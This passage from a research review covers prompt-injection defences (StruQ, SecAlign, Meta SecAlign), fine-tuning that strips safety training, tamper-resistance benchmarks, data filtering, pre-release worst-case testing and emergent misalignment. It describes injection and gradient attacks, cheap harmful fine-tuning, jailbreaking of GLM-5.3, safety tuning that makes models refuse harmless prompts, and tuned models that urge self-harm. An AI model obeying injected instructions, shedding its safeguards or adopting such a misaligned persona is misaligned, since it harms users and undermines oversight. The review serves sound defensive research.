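Chen and colleagues tested these additions on LLaMA without the filter or the reserved tokens. The best of six hand-written attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the undefended model. Adding plain stray instructions to the training data cut this to 16%, adding fake answers cut it to 3%, and adding both cut it to zero. Training the model to reject unfamiliar markers led it to start refusing legitimate queries and raised the best attack's success rate to 70%.

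### What StruQ achieved

The main test added the sentence "Print exactly Hacked!" to the data in 208 queries and counted how often the model obeyed. The undefended models in the table had the same base as the defended ones, but with ordinary instruction tuning. Usefulness is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003.

| Measure (%) | LLaMA, undefended | LLaMA, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
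|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written attack | 96 | 1 | 96 | 2 |
| Attack written by another model | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Gradient-based attack (GCG) | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |
| Usefulness | 67.2 | 67.6 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

StruQ stopped nearly all the hand-written attacks with little loss of usefulness. Defences that only change the prompt did far worse. One hand-written attack succeeded 96% of the time on undefended LLaMA, 83% with a warning in the prompt, 39% with a reminder of the task at the end of the data, and 0% with StruQ.

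The automated attacks succeeded more often because they tailor the injection to each query, whereas StruQ's training uses randomly chosen stray instructions. GCG also needs the model's weights and about 256,000 queries for each example, so its 58% success rate is closer to a worst case than to what most attackers could achieve.

StruQ suits programs whose developers can mark which text is instruction and which is data, but not open-ended chatbots, since few users would want to label the parts of their own messages.

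### SecAlign and preference training

StruQ trains by imitation, which raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model a wrong one. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ replies of length L, so making one of them more likely may do little to reduce the probability of the reply an attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on both right and wrong answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used in Tülu 3's preference stage. The better answer in each pair responds to the real instruction, and the worse one responds to the injected instruction. Chen and colleagues set the constant β in the DPO loss to 0.1. At that setting, if training leaves the log probability of the better answer unchanged and lowers that of the worse one by 20, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

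A simpler loss would subtract one log probability from the other, but models trained that way tend to become incoherent. DPO's comparison with the starting model limits how far the model drifts. On LLaMA, the average log probability of the injected answers was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign, while the right answers stayed about as likely.

The training pairs come from cleaned Alpaca, a corrected version of Alpaca's dataset. Any public instruction dataset would work if some of its examples have separate data in which to hide an instruction. The hidden instruction comes from another example, whose answer serves as the wrong answer, so nobody has to write or rank anything. StruQ also used cleaned Alpaca, which made the comparison between the two methods fair.

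SecAlign needs a model that already follows instructions. Chen and colleagues gave three base models ordinary instruction tuning first, and also applied the method to two finished assistants. The table shows the success rate of the strongest of three automated attacks:

| Starting model (%) | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base | 97 | 60 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 95 | 41 | 1 |
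| Llama 3 8B, base | 98 | 43 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97 | 45 | 8 |

No hand-written attack in the main test succeeded on any SecAlign model. Their usefulness, again judged against text-davinci-003, did not fall by more than a point. The two models tested on general knowledge lost two to three points on that test.

Chen and colleagues recommend starting from a finished assistant, arguing that richer instruction tuning may make a model easier to secure. Their results give this little support, since the base and finished versions of Mistral scored the same and those of Llama 3 differed by one point.

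### The 2025 re-evaluation

The tests in both papers had relied mainly on one injected sentence. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) downloaded the StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 8B and tested them with many injected tasks. One set covered seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and the other used multiple-choice questions. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1. Usefulness is the model's score with no attack, and the attack columns measure how well it carried out the injected task instead of its own.

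| Version of Llama 3 8B | Usefulness, language tasks | Usefulness, multiple choice | Gradient attack, language tasks | Gradient attack, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From base, undefended | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From base, StruQ | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| From base, SecAlign | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Instruct, undefended | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruct, StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
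| Instruct, SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

SecAlign still helped, but much less than one would expect from the original 8% and 9%. When Jia and colleagues tailored the attack to the defences, SecAlign's scores rose to between 0.46 and 0.88. The gradient attacks are slow, so these figures come from only 50 language cases and 25 multiple-choice cases. Sampling error alone could put the 0.68 anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.85, but even 0.46 is several times the original figure.

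The defences held up better against a hand-written attack. The defended models scored between 0.03 and 0.14, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for the undefended ones. Some of the remaining attack successes on the multiple-choice set may be coincidental, since a model that ignores the injected question and answers the original one incorrectly can still choose the letter the attacker wanted.

The re-evaluation also found that the defences made the assistants less useful, which the original comparison had missed. That comparison tested each assistant against text-davinci-003, an old model that both the defended and undefended assistants easily beat, so it hid the difference between them. When a GPT-4-based judge compared defended versions of Llama 3 Instruct directly with the undefended model, SecAlign's version won only 36% of the time and StruQ's won 22%.

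The versions built from the base model lost three to five points on the absolute scores, while the defended Instruct versions lost ten to seventeen. They also ended up at least as useful as the defended Instruct versions, despite starting from a weaker assistant. This is probably because Meta had already tuned Llama 3 Instruct on much better data, and the defensive training pulled it back towards text-davinci-003's answers in cleaned Alpaca. A model tuned only on Alpaca would not have had those earlier gains to lose. The evidence on usefulness therefore favours building these two defences in from the start, but the evidence on security is mixed, because SecAlign on the Instruct model resisted the gradient attack better on language tasks and about equally well on multiple choice.

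### Meta SecAlign

The closest thing to a reply is *Meta-SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), who include four of SecAlign's six authors. They concede that SecAlign makes models less useful and report a worse case than the critics did. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks that a model completes by calling software tools, the undefended Llama 3.3 70B Instruct completed 59.8% of the tasks and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

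They traced the failure to two features of the training data. One was that SecAlign always put the stray instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. In an agent, a model that acts through tools, the developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request comes last, so the defended model ignored the request and returned nothing. Meta SecAlign instead puts about half of the stray instructions at the start of the data.

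The other feature was the source of the training answers. Cleaned Alpaca's answers were worse than the 70-billion-parameter model's own and in a different style, so some of the training went into copying that style. Meta SecAlign has the undefended model write both answers, one to the clean query and one to the stray instruction by itself. The researchers tested each change separately. The last column comes from SEP, a set of about 9,100 text tasks, each with its own injected instruction.

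| Training of Llama 3.3 70B (%) | AgentDojo tasks completed | SEP injections followed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8 | 99.7 |
| Own answers, injections at the end | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Own answers, injections at both ends | 84.5 | 4.0 |
| text-davinci-003's answers, both ends | 15.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5's answers, both ends | 57.7 | 36.2 |

Training on GPT-5's answers produced a worse defence than training on Llama 3.3's own answers, even though GPT-5 is a much stronger model. The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% should be treated with some caution, because the training also happened to fix two tool-calling faults in the undefended Llama. The same training method lowered AgentDojo scores by one to two points on two Qwen models and on Llama 4 Scout, which is probably a fairer measure of how much the defence reduces performance.

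Meta SecAlign remains vulnerable to gradient attacks. GCG succeeded on 47.1% of queries to the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.8% for SecAlign and 98.1% with no defence. The rate was 20.7% on the 8-billion-parameter version. Meta SecAlign's weights are public, so an attacker can run GCG on the same model that a company has deployed. Chen and colleagues state that prompt injection is not solved.

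The Meta SecAlign defence is a LoRA adapter that whoever runs the model can scale up or down without further training. Setting the scale to zero restores the original model. All of the Meta SecAlign models start from instruction-tuned models, so this line of work no longer uses base models. Its main fix was to keep Alpaca's answers from overwriting what the instruction-tuned model already did well.

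### Safety examples in instruction data

A builder can also mix refusals into the instruction data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest LLaMA base model on 20,000 cleaned Alpaca examples. They read 50 of the model's replies to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. They then trained other copies of the base model on the same data plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests in these examples came from a public Anthropic collection, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, which were mostly refusals.

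Harmfulness, as scored by a classifier, began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On a reading test, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. The patterns were similar on a larger LLaMA and on Falcon, another base model.

Safety training also caused needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues wrote or borrowed 50 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as if they were dangerous. The researchers suspect that it reacted to words like "kill" because its training data had too few safe prompts of this kind. The prompts were chosen to provoke this error, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower.

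The Anthropic collection is mostly questions, and the researchers had GPT-3.5 turn each one into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. Models trained on the original questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than those trained on the rewritten versions.

This may explain a less encouraging result from the same year. Jain and colleagues trained the smallest LLaMA on Alpaca's data, but about a fifth of the time they used harmful prompts from the same collection, with a stock apology as the answer. Harmful requests still succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 95% without the refusals, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time either way. Their test requests were instructions, and they do not describe rewriting the training prompts to match. The single stock reply may also have taught the model less than varied replies would have. The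 two studies used different scoring rules, so the contrast is only suggestive. Bianchi and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and expected skilled attackers to get past their models.

### What deployed systems use

Separating trusted from untrusted text is now normal practice. In 2024 OpenAI published the instruction hierarchy, a method that trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and both above text returned by tools, and built it into GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of StruQ, which they had released several months earlier, though the resemblance does not prove that OpenAI took the idea from them. Libraries such as OpenAI's Harmony, made for its open-weight models, now handle the markers that separate messages. The developer labels each message with its source, and the library keeps data from being presented as an instruction.

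Early results for the hierarchy conflict. GPT-4o mini followed a simple injection only 1% of the time in the SecAlign paper's test, but Jia and colleagues, with their more varied tasks, measured attack scores of 0.68 and 0.75. Chen and colleagues later compared newer commercial systems with their own model, using fixed attacks that do not adapt to the target:

| System (attack success, %) | Tool-using tasks (AgentDojo) | Text tasks (SEP) |
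|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3 | 74.6 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 1.9 | 4.0 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resist prompt injections well when using tools, where obeying an injection could do real damage, but they often follow stray instructions in ordinary text. Some of their resistance may come from filters rather than training.

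Safety examples in instruction data have become routine too, at least among developers who publish their training recipes. The share of safety prompts in Tülu 3's instruction data is roughly four times the share that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient for LLaMA. For prompt injection, the SecAlign paper recommends combining trained defences with detectors and with limits on what the surrounding software may do.

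## Experiments on whether safeguards survive further fine-tuning

Safety tuning works by changing a model's weights, so anyone who trains the model further can undo it, sometimes without meaning to. Researchers have measured how little training this takes and have tried to build safeguards that survive more of it. Before releasing a model, some developers now also test what an attacker could do with it by removing its safeguards themselves.

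### Harmful and harmless training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two assistants that normally refuse harmful requests: the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune by uploading examples. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

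Some of the training sets paired harmful requests with compliant answers. Others were harmless, including Alpaca's data and Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks.

| Model and training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
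| Llama 2-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average harmfulness score from 1.13 to 4.75 and cost less than $0.20. Llama 2-Chat's score rose from 1.06 to 3.58 with ten examples and to 4.54 with a hundred. The starting rates vary because the researchers used a different system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before a conversation) with each kind of data.

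Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened the safeguards much less, but the effect is too large to be chance. With 330 requests, the sampling error on Llama 2-Chat's 16.1% is about 4 percentage points either way. Dolly, which has human-written answers, had a similar effect, so the problem isn't limited to generated data.

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the models to put obedience first. Both models then answered almost any harmful request. A provider that screens its customers' training data for harmful text would probably have let these examples through.

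### Why harmless data weakens refusal

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites earlier learning that the new data does not reinforce. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Nearly every answer in Alpaca's data follows the instruction, so fine-tuning on it trains the model to comply and almost never to refuse.

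The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Bianchi and colleagues made LLaMA much safer by adding a few hundred refusals to Alpaca's data. This result fits both explanations, since the refusals reward declining and also give the model practice at it. A better test would compare harmless datasets that differ in how often the answers comply.

A more specific explanation is that safety tuning mostly changes how a reply begins. The model then tends to continue whatever it started, whether that is a refusal such as "I can't help with that" or an answer. To undo this, fine-tuning only has to shift the probabilities of a few opening tokens, because the model learned everything else in pretraining. Alpaca's answers mostly go straight to the content, so training on them would shift those probabilities.

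Many of the known fine-tuning attacks stop working if an unmodified model writes the first few words of each reply, which supports this explanation. But some attacks get past this defence, so the opening words can't be the whole explanation.

Removing refusals matters more in a more capable model, because a small model will also try to answer dangerous questions but is less likely to get them right. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and they measured it in the Llama 3 and Qwen families. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* gives results for Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Scores rose with model size, and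 the larger models scored as high or higher after their safeguards were removed.

### TamperBench

Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. Many groups have published defences meant to improve it, each with its own tests, but such tests can be unreliable. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

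Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. The models included base models, instruction-tuned models and five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences. Two kinds of tampering used harmless training data, to imitate a developer who weakens a model's safeguards by accident, and six used harmful data. The ninth altered the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

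An attacker can keep trying until something works, so the researchers ran 40 trials of each attack on each model. They kept the trial that produced the most harmful model, counting only trials in which the score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth (from 40% to 36%, for example). Without this condition, a search can select models that comply with every request but can no longer do much harm.

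On StrongREJECT, a measure of harmfulness, a reply that complies and gets 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness scores 0.75. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced an average score above 0.74. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with prompts that use a particular style of jailbreak.

StrongREJECT is only one way to score harm. Across the tampered models, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated at 0.54 with increases on Qi and colleagues' test and at 0.71 with increases on JailbreakBench. The tests agree enough to support the finding that every model failed, but small differences between models are not reliable.

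The comparison of base and tuned models gave less consistent results. There was some sign that post-training changes how well a model resists tampering, but the effect was in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. Testing only one of these families, even at several sizes, would have missed this difference and could have led to a seemingly solid conclusion that was wrong for the other.

The reason for the reversal is unknown. Hossain and colleagues note that Meta gave the Llama models substantial safety training, while the details for Qwen are unpublished. Recent base models may also contain some instruction data already, so "base" may not mean the same thing in both families. A base model also has few refusals to lose, so its tamper resistance is an odd thing to measure.

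TamperBench supports the claim that someone with the weights can remove an open model's refusals, at least in models of this size. It doesn't establish whether instruction tuning generally makes refusals easier or harder to remove. That would require results from several model families, and preferably a controlled experiment that starts from a single base model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

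One strategy is to prepare the model for the attack during training. The developer makes a copy, trains the copy on harmful data for a number of steps and measures how it then behaves. The developer next adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeats the process many times. In general form, the loss is

L(θ) = L_useful(θ) + λ L_safe(A(θ))

where θ is the original weights, A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack and λ sets how much resistance counts relative to usefulness. The second term is expensive to compute, because every step of the defence contains a small training run. Other methods skip the simulation and try to disrupt the internal computations that lead to harmful answers.

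TamperBench tested 21 models, including the published versions of five such defences, and all five failed under at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and found that most failed. This may be because training can cover only the attacks that the developer includes in A, while an attacker can choose another dataset, step size or method. A search over 40 trials approximates that choice reasonably well.

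Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make tampering harder. Whether that helps depends on who is attacking, and one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model. People have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained out of them.

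### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Another strategy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. Someone who removes the model's refusals then still has to teach it that knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the best-known test of whether safeguards survive further fine-tuning. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from random weights, filtering out biology text that could help with weapons. They then fine-tuned the models on research papers on the same subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By comparison, Qi and colleagues' attacks used at most 100 harmful examples.

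The test was demanding because the attack used the papers from which the WMDP exam questions were drawn. The blog version of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* counts the filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's exam score stays below that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The score stayed below that level throughout, and general ability was unaffected. The filtering took under 1% of the computation needed for pretraining, but it also removed many harmless documents.

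The filtered models could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against a user who lacks the source material, and much less against one who has it and wants help understanding it. A multiple-choice exam is also only a rough measure of the ability to make anything.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the harmless text. It finds that filtering works better as models grow. The largest models learned the filtered subject only as well as if they had been trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation.

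In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of short posts by a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, one reader replied to O'Brien that a model with a good general grasp of chemistry and biology should be able to work out the dangerous parts, so filtering would succeed only on models that aren't very intelligent. If the models in the experiment were already doing this, filtering should have become less effective with size, but it became more effective. The experiment can't rule out a change at the much larger scale of today's best models.

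Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. O'Brien finds this hard to reconcile with the positive studies and wants more research done in public. Developers often don't disclose how much they filtered, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was too weak or the method fails on a larger model. Web access may also help explain the difference, because OpenAI let its model browse the web in its biology experiments and filtering is known to work less well when a model can retrieve information.

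According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but it does not last when the aim is to prevent a simple tendency such as toxicity or to remove one niche topic. This distinction accounts for some of the other conflicting results. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

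NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in tests by the American and British governments, safeguards did not stop Moonshot's Kimi K3 model from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces a single model with fixed abilities, and a biologist or security engineer may need what the filter removed. Its researchers have worked on confining such knowledge to a removable part of the weights. A developer could then keep the full model for approved users and publish the rest. This would be safe only if the knowledge stayed in the removable part, which researchers would again need to test with fine-tuning attacks.

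### Worst-case tests before release

An ordinary safety test cannot distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that has it but refuses to use it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* points out that fine-tuning the model to comply can distinguish the two. If the ability comes back after a little training, the model already had it. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has good reason to try this fine-tuning before release.

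*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method the researchers called malicious fine-tuning. The paper doesn't cover AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework for severe risks. According to OpenAI's summary, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the researchers used reinforcement learning in both areas. For biology, they trained gpt-oss with web browsing on tasks related to creating a threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it to act as a programming agent in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

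The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" capability level in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, it might be slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate. OpenAI had more computing power and training expertise than most attackers, so its attempt gives some indication of what they could do with the methods of August 2025. The result is only a lower limit, since a later attacker may have better methods or better tools to connect to the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it could not recall the weights if it was wrong.

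Even if every measurement were perfect, each new release would pass the comparison with other open models if it added only slightly to the best one before it, and after ten releases the total increase may be large. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, doesn't rise with each release.

### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, followed a similar procedure for Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case abilities, and testing by four outside organisations. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. The company concluded that the weights were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

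This extends OpenAI's practice because outsiders took part before release and the company also asked whether the model would make harmful abilities easier to use, which comparing peak ability does not measure. The company says that finding a model does not advance the frontier is "important but not sufficient".

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions variants with the refusals suppressed, but its safety scores are for the ordinary model. Higher is better in each column:

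| Model (%) | FORTRESS, adversarial requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0 | 55.1 | 98.7 |

The last column measures safe behaviour, whereas TamperBench uses the same test to measure unsafe behaviour. All five models score 98% or more, but their responses to plain requests can't show how they would behave after tampering. The model card bases its conclusion about worst-case risk on the experiments with suppressed refusals, but gives no figures for them.

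Such variants can also be poor substitutes for the model a determined attacker would produce. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that existing models of this kind still refuse some harmful requests and sometimes express regret after answering. It also reports that simple training against refusal often causes the same problems, along with broader misbehaviour. A test that uses a partly compliant variant will underestimate what the model can do.

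Thinking Machines Lab first released its next model, Inkling 2 Small, only through its own fine-tuning service, on 5 November. It planned to release the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The delay meant the company could keep the weights private if testing found a serious problem.

Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested another company's model after its release, so the results could inform defenders but not the decision to publish the model. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. When the model launched in August, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. By the time of Anthropic's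 study, anyone could download the weights.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show which model had better safety tuning, because people can run GLM-5.3 themselves, while Claude is a service that its provider can monitor and filter.

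The capability results are more worrying. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the study, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, did so in 56 of 410. The difference could easily be chance. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero.

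Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. That is thousands of times what Qi and colleagues paid to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, but it would hardly deter a criminal group. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the argument for closed models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reached a similar view on the main point twelve days earlier, when it rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

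### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Half of Qi and colleagues' evidence came from a closed model. Gomes (2026) builds on this in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that if fine-tuning removes safeguards wherever a provider offers it, restricting the release of weights addresses only one route to the problem and leaves the underlying weakness in place.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo have the same weakness. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues used the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to produce models that fully complied with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Earlier attacks had triggered the providers' content filters or lowered the quality of the answers.

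Providers can inspect a customer's training job, but nobody can do this once the weights are public. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines the training data and compares the model before and after fine-tuning. In more than 1,400 audits covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. Ordinary screening of the data caught none of these attacks.

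At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch five or six of them and also flag about 100 harmless ones. A provider would have to check about 19 flagged jobs for each malicious one it found. The agent also struggled with benign data that slightly weakens safety, the effect Qi and colleagues had found with Alpaca.

Gomes is right that closed weights alone do not prevent this kind of tampering, but a provider that keeps its weights closed can still filter the tuned model's replies, close an account, or stop offering fine-tuning for its most dangerous models. After Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, it could do none of these things to the copies people had downloaded.

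## Models trained to misbehave so that the causes can be studied

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models to test whether their safeguards would survive. Other researchers use fine-tuning to give a model a known flaw, then study whether the flaw spreads, whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it, and what removes it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

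The experiment needs a control, a second copy of the model trained the same way on similar data without the harmful part. With open weights, researchers can also publish the flawed model, usually as a low-rank adapter, for others to test.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. The tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators and recommended crimes, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also told users to electrocute themselves. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from the weakened refusals that ordinary fine-tuning can cause, because the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

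One control model was trained on secure code, and another on the same insecure code but with requests that gave an educational reason, such as a security course. Neither showed the effect in the original tests. The educational control is more informative because its code is nearly identical to the insecure model's and only the apparent purpose differs.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of how widespread the effect is.

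The effect was much weaker in the open Qwen2.5 models. Nadaf repeated the comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model, using the eight questions. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the higher rate for insecure code that defined the effect was missing.

It is clearer in larger Qwen models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained two closed and two open models on Betley and colleagues' data, and GPT-4o scored their answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour:

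| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, while training on insecure code lowered it by 32. Without the secure-code control, a reader would attribute the entire 32-point drop to the code being insecure.

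### Small open models and the search for a mechanism

To make emergent misalignment easier to study, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) recount in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that these datasets produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and that training a rank-1 adapter in a few layers was enough. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates for three models of this kind on 168 questions outside the training subjects. The rates were 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

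The same group looked for a cause in the activations and found a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change, that made a model misaligned when they added it and less misaligned when they removed it. Models trained on different datasets had very similar directions. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues proposed why the flaw spreads. A model can fit the training data by becoming bad in general or on one subject only, and the general solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable.

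OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reached a related explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. Incorrect advice in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, but correct advice did not. They then split the model's activations into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after the training. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the tuned models.

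In the same experiment, a version of GPT-4o with no safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so forgetting how to refuse can't be the whole explanation.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in a previously well-behaved model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned how a villain talks during pretraining, and training on bad advice makes that character more likely to appear.

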